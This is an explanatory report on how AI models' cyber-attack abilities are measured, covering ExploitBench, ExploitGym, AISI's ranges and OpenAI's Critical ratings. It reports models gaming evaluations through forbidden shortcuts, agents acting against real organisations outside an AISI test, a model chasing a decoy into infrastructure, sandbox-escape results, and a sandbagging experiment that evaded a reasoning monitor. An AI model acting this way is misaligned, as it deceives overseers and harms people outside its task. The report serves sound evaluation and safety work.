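Decipher reports that the benchmark began as two separate projects, one at the University of California, Berkeley, by the group that had built CyberGym, and one at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. The two groups discovered that they were planning similar tests and decided to work together. The German group's idea came from discussions with Google researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies among the co-authors, commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped with some of the runs.

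Anthropic ran the tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. The paper notes that Mythos Preview received extra instructions that the other models did not, although Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. Neither account shows whether the extra instructions affected the result. Three competitors put their names to the paper, which gives some protection against any one of them biasing it.

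### One run, two scores

On ExploitBench, a model might reach the faulty code (2 steps), trigger the flaw in all the ways the benchmark checks for (3 steps), and gain one of the four kinds of control inside the sandbox (1 step) before getting stuck. It would complete 6 of 16 steps and score 37.5%. ExploitGym would score the same run 0, the same as a run in which the model refused to start.

ExploitBench's main score is the average share of steps completed over all runs and flaws, as Epoch AI explains. This average can hide the number of complete exploits a model writes, which matters most to a defender. A model that completes exactly six steps on all 41 flaws scores 37.5% without writing a single complete exploit. A model that writes complete exploits for 15 flaws and completes no steps on the other 26 scores 36.6%, but it is far more dangerous. The count of arbitrary code executions should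 therefore accompany the average. For Mythos Preview without coaching, The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives an average of 9.55 steps, or 60%, and arbitrary code execution on 44% of flaws.

ExploitGym's rule avoids this problem but doesn't measure partial progress. A model that reached the last step on every flaw but always failed there would still score 0.

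### How the settings change a score

**Attempts.** A model that has a 20% chance of exploiting a flaw in one run has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs, and 67% in five, if the runs are independent. ExploitBench's figure of 18 for Mythos Preview takes the best of three runs. Cheng and colleagues add a second set of three, in which the software prompted the model to keep working or wrap up, and the figure rises to 21. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect ExploitBench score, but that score pools five attempts per flaw, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Counting the best of several runs is reasonable for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software, but it overstates the chances of one who gets a single try at a live system.

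**Time and token budgets.** Opus 4.6 made nearly all its progress on ExploitGym in the first half hour and gained almost nothing when the limit was extended from two hours to six. Mythos Preview was still adding successes late in the six hours. A short time limit therefore understates the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write, which is closer to limiting its cost. Epoch AI compares models on AISI's ranges at 100 million tokens, except for the old GPT-4o, which had a limit of 10 million and stopped improving well before reaching it.

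Lee and Brumley capped turns because a time limit would penalise models on slow servers and a cost limit would penalise expensive ones. A turn limit can also distort results. OpenAI built a similar test from 20 newer V8 flaws, on which its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a 300-turn cap and 11.5% with fewer limits. This weakens the argument that the turn limit did not hold the May models back, although the model and the flaws were different. On ExploitGym, OpenAI removed the six-hour limit and expected little effect, because its models were fast enough to finish in that time.

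**Tools and coaching.** The software around a model also affects its score. With nudges, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 ExploitBench flaws, up from 13 without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8 with nudges, partly because technical errors ended more of its runs. Running GPT-5.5 in Codex improved its results about as much as the nudges did, at a fifth of the cost.

Such differences make it risky to compare scores from separate publications. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% on ExploitGym, nearly twice its result in the original paper of 120 successes, or 13.4%. More time may account for part of the increase.

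Turning protections on cut Mythos Preview's ExploitGym total by 71% and GPT-5.5's by 83%, so Mythos Preview's total went from about 1.3 times GPT-5.5's to about 2.1 times. The totals with protections on are probably a little low, because models were not retested on tasks they had failed by bad luck the first time.

**Unsolvable tasks.** Some flaws cannot give any attacker arbitrary code execution. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the flaws in their test allow it, but they told Epoch AI privately that they thought 60–70% would with protections off. Epoch AI takes the midpoint, 65% or about 584 flaws, as the highest possible score. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17.5% of all the flaws but 27% of those 584.

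The estimate is rough, because nobody has a working exploit for every flaw in the set. It leaves the order of the models unchanged but puts them all closer to the maximum possible score. GPT-6 Astra's 42.4%, for instance, becomes about two thirds of the estimated maximum. The estimate also makes Opus 4.7's early exits look more reasonable, since the model may sometimes have been right that a flaw was not exploitable, and the scoring gives no credit for that.

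Several of these settings probably explain much of the gap between Mythos Preview's scores on V8, which were 44% in ExploitBench and 9% in ExploitGym. ExploitBench used flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected to be exploitable, showed the model the fix and counted the best of three runs. ExploitGym used flaws without that screening, withheld the fix and allowed one run. The lower score is the better guide to how the model would do on a V8 flaw picked at random. But attackers choose promising flaws and try more than once, so the higher score is closer to what they could expect.

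## What has the UK's AI Security Institute found?

AISI, the British government institute that tests leading models, mainly uses capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. In the spring of 2024 the best models could barely complete its beginner-level tasks. In November 2026 an OpenAI model took control of a simulated company network in all twelve attempts, although the network had many recommended defences and AISI had not planted a way in.

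The models worked alone, and for its main cyber tests AISI disabled the filters that developers use to block misuse. The scores are therefore evidence of what the models can do on their own, not of how much they help people or what they do in ordinary use.

AISI depends on developers for access to their models. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI has £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart, CAISI, has roughly $10 million for 2026.

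### 2024 and 2025: from beginner tasks to the first expert ones

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, covering cyber attacks, chemistry, biology and models' ability to act on their own. In November and December of that year, it published test results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It had tested both models before their release, jointly with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute.

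Those early tests are now mostly a baseline for measuring later progress. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines two years of results and covers models released up to that October. It sorts cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to solve them. The lowest is for technical people with no security background. Apprentice tasks need up to a year of experience, practitioner tasks come next, and expert tasks typically need more than ten years.

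In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. Two years later the best models completed half of them. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete even one expert task.

Models were still poor at joining steps together. One of AISI's ranges in this period contained nine flags, each of which took a sequence of actions to reach, and the report gives results for the first three. Models increasingly reached the first flag, which was the easiest, but rarely the second or third, even though they could try each flag without having reached the one before.

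AISI had reason to think its scores were too low. Its engineers spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave one leading model, without changing the model itself, and the model's success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. It also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. A determined attacker could make similar improvements, so a test without them probably understates what that attacker could get from the model.

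### The cyber time horizon

Success rates are hard to compare over time because they depend on how difficult the tasks are. AISI therefore also estimates a model's time horizon, using a method from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long a human expert would need.

Experts estimate how long each task would take a person. The model then attempts all the tasks, and testers fit a curve to its success rate, which usually falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. For example, a model that solves 95% of ten-minute tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks has a horizon of half an hour at 80% reliability and two hours at 50%. AISI repeats this for successive models and reports how long the horizon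 takes to double.

The horizon is based on how long a task would take a human expert, not how long the model works on it. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a reverse engineering task that might take a human expert about 12 hours, according to Digital Today. On AISI's scale, it would count as a 12-hour task. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code.

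The horizon at 50% reliability rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at eight months, which it described as an upper bound. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the conditions attached to the new figure, which is for 80% reliability, counts from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and allows each model 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.)

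The revision matters more than it may seem to because the growth compounds. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t/d* over *t* months. A year contains 1.5 doublings at eight months each, or about 2.55 at 4.7 months each.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | A one-hour horizon after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2 hours 50 minutes | 8 hours |
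| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 5 hours 50 minutes | about 34 hours |

After one year, the horizon on the faster trend is about twice as long as on the slower one, and after two years it is more than four times as long. Small changes in the doubling time also matter. British ministers told business leaders in April 2026 that capabilities were doubling every four months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year. If they rounded down from 4.7 months, that raised the implied annual growth by about a third.

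Part of the revision may come from the choice of starting date. AISI's earlier chart went back to early 2023, while the February estimate starts in late 2024 and so leaves out the slower years. Starting later makes sense if reasoning models changed the pace, but the two figures cover different periods and so aren't directly comparable.

Experts estimated how long the tasks would take humans, so if they tend to overestimate the hardest ones, the time horizon will seem to grow faster than it does. The tasks are also isolated exercises in what AISI calls a "narrow cyber suite". They cover several skills, and AISI has not published a separate doubling time for exploit development.

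### Spring 2026: the first complete network takeovers

AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 later the same month, using its hardest capture-the-flag tasks and two simulated environments called ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking over all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, which runs machinery.

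| Model | Expert-level tasks solved | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 73% | 3 of 10 attempts | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 3 of 10 attempts | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the figures in the first row. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, so Mythos Preview's 73% success rate a year later is a very large change. Digital Today reports a lower figure for Mythos Preview, 68.6%, from AISI's later assessment of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is slightly behind one of these figures and slightly ahead of the other, so the two models seem to have been about equal.

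That percentage measures more than the ability to write exploits. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the suite as 95 tasks across the four levels. The advanced tasks cover exploit development for several kinds of memory flaw, reverse engineering, attacks on cryptography, and unpacking disguised malware, so a model could score well overall while being weaker at exploits than at the rest. GPT-5.5 also solved 99% of the practitioner tasks, so only the expert tasks could still distinguish between the strongest models.

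Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Its other seven attempts therefore averaged only about 18 steps, so most of its advantage came from the three it completed. As with ExploitBench, the number of complete attacks matters more than the average progress.

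Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the test didn't show whether it could attack the industrial part. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, was the first to complete this range. It also completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version, though chance could explain a good part of the difference. "Mythos Preview" therefore refers to at least two versions with different results, and a score under that name is hard to interpret without its date.

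GPT-5.5's results led AISI to conclude that the gains it had seen in Mythos Preview were not limited to a single family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Until then, the jump could have been a peculiarity of one company's training. AISI attributed the gains to general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If that is right, developers should expect their models to become capable of hacking even if they don't train them for it, and the ability will be difficult to remove without making the models worse at ordinary programming.

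The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* quotes AISI as writing that both models also "substantially exceeded" the trend it had drawn in February. The article adds that AISI could not tell whether this was a new, faster trend or a single jump. Two models released within weeks of each other show that the horizon in April was longer than predicted, but only later models could show whether it was also growing faster.

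### What the spring tests left out

From its tests on The Last Ones range, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the range had no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The model also started inside the network, so it never had to break in from the internet.

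Other limits make the scores too low. AISI stopped each attempt on the ranges at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. In July 2026 AISI published research on this problem, and MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

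In the same research, AISI found that raising a model's computing budget changes how capable the model appears, which tasks it can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving. The 4.7-month estimate for the time horizon used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what AISI allowed on the ranges. If newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones do, as AISI's results on The Last Ones suggest, tests with a low limit will miss some of the progress.

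Some of these limits make the scores too low and others make them too high, so nobody can correct the scores just by raising or lowering them. The April result is best read as a minimum for what the model could do to an undefended network, and is weak evidence about a defended one. AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and said it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. It also uses The Last Ones to track open-weight models, and in July 2026 it found the best of them four to seven months behind closed models on its cyber tests.

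### Shortcuts, and a pause in testing

In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in some attempts at each of its cyber capability evaluations, reaching the goal through shortcuts that the rules did not allow.

A prohibited shortcut can make a score too high. A capture-the-flag task measures a skill only if the model has to use that skill to get the flag. If the model gets the flag some other way, automatic scoring still records a success unless someone checks the method. In ExploitGym, checking whether the model had used the assigned flaw removed 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 apparent successes, although many of those were probably real exploits of a different flaw. AISI's finding doesn't show that its own scores are off by nearly that much, but it does mean that a small difference between two models may reflect how often each one cheated.

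Real attackers don't follow rules either, so a model's shortcut isn't always evidence that it lacks skill. Exploiting a second, unplanned flaw in the target is a real finding, but a mistake in how the testers set up the exercise would not exist in a real company.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more serious problem that came to light later that month. In 10 of 122 attempts at a routine cyber test, agents took actions against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI had given the agents internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests, so that they could download tools as an attacker would. It found no evidence of resulting harm, but paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response to the incident.

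AISI was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how the institute designs its tests.

The pause kept AISI from running its riskiest tests for about two months, while developers were releasing models quickly. AISI therefore has the least data from the period that would best show whether the spring jump continued. The new controls also make later scores harder to compare with earlier ones. A model that could download any tool in June may have access to fewer in November, so a lower score would not necessarily mean a weaker model.

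The investigation also found a problem that makes scores too low. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution, so its failure was very weak evidence about its ability. AISI has since added checks that its tasks can be solved in the intended way.

The US government had asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, which may have further limited AISI's findings. The government later dropped the request, according to an October report in the Telegraph that The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) summarises. Early access gives AISI and the NCSC time to warn organisations before the public can use a model.

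### December 2026: Zero Energy

On 1 December AISI published results from its hardest range so far, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that it completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

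Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest description of its defences. The company's network has separate parts for general business, management and research. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated computer, and staff sign in through a central system. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic to make it harder for an intruder to read or alter. Software on the computers looks for and blocks malicious activity.

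In The Last Ones, the designers placed weaknesses in a sequence, so a route to the end existed. Zero Energy had no planned route, so to succeed a model had to find a weakness that professionals had overlooked while trying to build a secure network.

The models began on a separate computer that could reach the network, without any of the company's passwords. Their only goal was to get administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network. To prove they had done so, they needed to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of one administrator's password. AISI gave them no other guidance.

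GPT-6.2 Astra's typical attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). These costs would hardly deter anyone who wanted to attack a company. Getting such a model without its safeguards would be harder than paying to run it.

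#### How much of the attack was exploit writing?

The score doesn't show this, because it only records whether the model reached the goal. AISI's description of the models' behaviour is more useful. Zorz quotes AISI as writing that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen models behave like this in any earlier range.

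Much of this probably counts as exploit writing, because the models devised new techniques to attack services that had no known opening. That is much closer to exploit development than reusing an exposed password. But ExploitBench and ExploitGym mostly score models on gaining control over a program's memory, while Zero Energy scores them on getting from one computer to another and finally obtaining a credential. That also takes exploration, planning and knowledge of how companies manage their accounts, so a model could improve greatly at Zero Energy without improving much at breaking out of a browser's sandbox.

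The result is strong evidence that models can now carry out a whole intrusion that includes some original exploit work, but weaker evidence of how good they are at the most difficult exploits in isolation.

#### What made the range easier or harder than a real company

AISI reported several conditions that helped the models. The most important is that the range had no security team or AI system to respond to an attack. Its computers had automatic protection, but the models could still spend many hours on experiments that a real team might have noticed. AISI has not yet carried out its April plan for ranges with real-time incident response.

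AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including one that isolates stored credentials from the rest of the computer, because they did not work well on simulated machines. This may have helped the models, whose goal was to obtain a credential. The software also lacked any fixes released from September onwards.

AISI had meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing computers before they could reach protected internal services, but an error in the settings of the range's router let them skip that stage. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range. Real networks also contain errors of this sort, often more of them.

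In other ways the range may have been harder to attack than a typical company. It had no real users to deceive and no forgotten old systems, both of which give attackers easy openings. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own computers, which AISI calls unusual. Most organisations now use cloud services to manage accounts. Success on Zero Energy therefore doesn't show how often a model would succeed against cloud-based companies, which could be easier or harder to attack.

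AISI also thinks its results may understate what the models can do. A model could perform better with better software around it, a larger budget or a person guiding it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

#### After Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests at the first attempt and that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The range already can't separate the two newest models by success rate. They differ only in speed and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed well under half the time and cost of its predecessor.

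GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every one, but the underlying progress may have been more gradual than that suggests. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that improves steadily can go from always failing to always succeeding within a single release. AISI called the results evidence of a "rapid advance" since April, which seems right given the difference between the two ranges. The results don't show whether the 4.7-month doubling time still holds, because a range result doesn't give a time horizon.

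AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but expects to test other developers' models on Zero Energy too. It said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy.

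## What has OpenAI concluded about its models?

OpenAI had rated both Astra models that solved Zero Energy "Critical", its highest level for cyber capability, before AISI published that result. At the end of 2025, all its models were still below "High", the next level down. OpenAI rates its own models and runs most of the tests behind the ratings. Irregular, which tests models on real software and hardware, examined GPT-6 Astra separately and found a large improvement but also a clear limit.

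### The High and Critical thresholds

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for identifying model abilities that could cause severe harm and deciding what protections they need. OpenAI first published it in December 2023, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI's ability to improve AI.

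OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of any severity and build working exploits for them, across "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can invent a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

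Roughly, OpenAI's High threshold concerns the quantity of attacks a model could carry out, and Critical concerns their difficulty. A model that could turn each week's newly fixed flaws into exploits without a specialist would be High, because a shortage of specialists limits such attacks. A model that was told only to get into a fully updated bank network, and did so by finding flaws nobody knew about, would be Critical. Both thresholds describe what a model can do by itself, so a rating doesn't measure how much the model helps human attackers or whether real attacks have occurred.

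The ratings involve a lot of judgement. OpenAI gives indicative pass marks for its biology tests, such as 31% on a set of virology questions, but the system card gives none for cyber tests. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence and recommends a rating, so two careful people could disagree about the level given the same cyber scores.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI explains that a model rated Critical needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. One reason is that, in addition to the danger from malicious users, the model could cause harm by taking actions nobody authorised, including during training and testing.

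### How the ratings changed

| Date | Model | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Below High |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, the first model at this level |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, the first model at this level |
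| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | High |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical |

GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, but OpenAI still rated the newer model below High. That rating is defensible because the High threshold concerns real operations, not prepared exercises. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired two tests it had used to assess High capability, its capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, because they were saturated.

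In July 2026 OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.6 that two of the family's three models, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and "pieces of exploits". But in tests they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, so OpenAI kept them at High.

A month later OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. In response, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. By 1 September it had more evidence and believed that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning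 that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

In September, OpenAI rated only its most powerful model, Astra, as Critical, and rated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative, as High. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out eight weeks later, in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's detailed review of the card, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the efficient model for everyday work. OpenAI also found that both new models had become easier to talk out of their safety rules, and responded by making them refuse more high-risk requests.

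### Astra's benchmark results

The table gives OpenAI's scores for Astra and three models that it rated High.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 older V8 flaws) | 78.5% | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| OpenAI's set of 20 newer V8 flaws | 5.5% or 11.5% | 31.5% or 39.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| ExploitGym (869 tasks) | 30.3% | 42.4% | 22.1% | 11.6% |
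| Sandbox Bench (22 targets) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Astra earned a perfect score on ExploitBench, meaning that it achieved arbitrary code execution on each of the 41 flaws in at least one of five attempts. It did so even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. Four months earlier, Mythos Preview had managed 18 of the flaws, or 21 with coaching.

OpenAI featured Astra's 100% ExploitBench score on the model's launch page, but warned in the system card that contamination may have inflated it. In one example from the card, Astra received the description and the fix for one flaw and failed to build a working exploit from them. It then recalled a different known flaw, worked out a technique from it, and used that to take control of the program. Such an exploit can earn full credit because ExploitBench's checker tests what an exploit achieves, not which flaw it uses.

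Remembering old flaws helps a model attack software that nobody has updated, but it would not help with a newly disclosed flaw. It also makes a test of older flaws a poor measure of how well a model develops exploits for new ones.

OpenAI therefore built its own test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. In an appendix later that month, OpenAI gave Astra's score as 31.5%. A cap on the number of turns may explain the difference, since a cap also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 5.5%.

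Part of the drop from 100% to 39% probably comes from a difference in scoring rather than from contamination. If each of the 20 flaws counted as solved or unsolved, every score would be a multiple of 5%. The published scores aren't, so they are probably average success rates per attempt, whereas the ExploitBench figure takes the best of five attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance of exploiting each flaw on every attempt, it would exploit about 92% of the flaws at least once in five attempts. Its successes probably clustered on the easier flaws, so a comparable best-of-five score would lie between 39% and 92%.

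OpenAI reports that Astra also found two zero-days in this test and used them in its exploits, although the flaws were supposed to be known ones. The company was in the process of disclosing the zero-days to the software's maintainers.

Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can find 183 flaws in the software browsers use to run web pages' code, Astra scored 85.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 79.1%. When the models were given the newer V8 flaws to exploit, Astra's score was more than three times GPT-5.6 Sol's. Epoch AI saw the same pattern in Mythos Preview.

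Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym is about 368 working exploits. The score is not directly comparable with the ones from May, because OpenAI used an updated version with 869 tasks instead of 898, capped tokens instead of time, and kept the model offline. Cheating had been a serious problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the new version makes it harder. OpenAI also gave both models some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks along with a decoy, a tempting way into the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, pursued the decoy in more than half of the attempts, while Astra never did. Astra's score is therefore less likely to contain hidden shortcuts, although Astra solved very few of the tasks in the decoy test legitimately.

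Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's own test, consists of 22 capture-the-flag challenges using software similar to what the company relies on to contain its models. Astra succeeded on four of the five programs that run other code, five of the fourteen that read files, and one of the three that control what leaves a system. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, so memory of published exploits can explain little of the result. OpenAI notes that its real systems have further barriers behind these programs. The test is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit new flaws, but weaker evidence that it can do so against fully hardened targets.

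Attackers often don't have a program's source code, in which case they usually have to reverse engineer the program before they can exploit it. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, but not exploit writing, on 262 compiled programs that were written privately to keep the answers out of models' training data. Astra solved 88.0% of them on the first attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%. With four attempts at each program, the scores rose to 99.2% and 68.7%.

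OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol only High because, as the table shows, it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol overall and far worse than Astra on new flaws. A low rating is reliable only if the model was trying on the tests, and OpenAI has found that this is becoming harder to check. In a separate experiment, the company instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the faked failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment did not involve cyber tests, and Astra was following instructions, but the result still means that weak scores from future models will be less reassuring than they used to be.

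### A browser and an operating system

The Critical rating depends most on two tests against real products, because the benchmarks mostly use known flaws or isolated programs. OpenAI asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, both hardened, and use them to take control. OpenAI has not named either product because some users may not have installed the fixes.

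In much AI-assisted security research, an expert suggests where to look and stops the model from following dead ends. Here OpenAI's experts could only supervise for safety and validate the results, without offering ideas or influencing the direction of the work. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections. They asked it to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

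Astra took less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws in the kernel and build an exploit that raised an ordinary user to full administrator. To use it, an attacker would already need to be running code on the machine. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws, but the system card published two days later describes the finished exploit as using one.

These results are much stronger than the benchmark scores because the flaws were new, the protections were on in the final versions, and nobody told the model where to look. The main weakness is that OpenAI picked both targets and has not reported how many other hardened products it tried, if any. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether Astra breaks into most such targets or succeeded on two of many.

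### What Irregular found

Irregular tested a much wider range of targets with FrontierCyber, a suite of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and they did not match the models' results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Elite challenges do seem harder. Astra solved none of the seven, which would happen only about 3% of the time if it had the same 39% chance of solving each one as it had on hard challenges. But if its chance were 20%, it would fail all seven about a fifth of the time, so this result does not show that Elite challenges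 are beyond its ability.

Astra found previously unknown flaws in mobile devices, a browser and a widely used database. The database exploit worked on the latest version available at the time and let an attacker with network access run code on the server. Astra also found a way for a phone app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them.

Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra did take control of the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox for that challenge. Under normal settings, the attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

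Astra's gains on Irregular's other test suites were also uneven. It succeeded in 59% of attempts at long, multi-stage attack scenarios, up from 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks about evading defences, it scored 52%, against Sol's 51%. Evasion matters in attacks on organisations with a security team, where an intruder has to go unnoticed long enough to finish.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

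OpenAI reports complete attacks on two hardened products, while Irregular reports none on a fully hardened target. These results are compatible because the test conditions differed. OpenAI let up to 64 agents work on a single product for as long as 41 hours in total, with access to source code and the web. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, and a model probably could not spend nearly as much effort on each of the 226 challenges. Experienced human attackers also fail against most hardened targets unless they can focus on one for a long time.

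In both tests, Astra gained control inside a browser. In OpenAI's test it then escaped the sandbox, a step that Irregular's setup left out.

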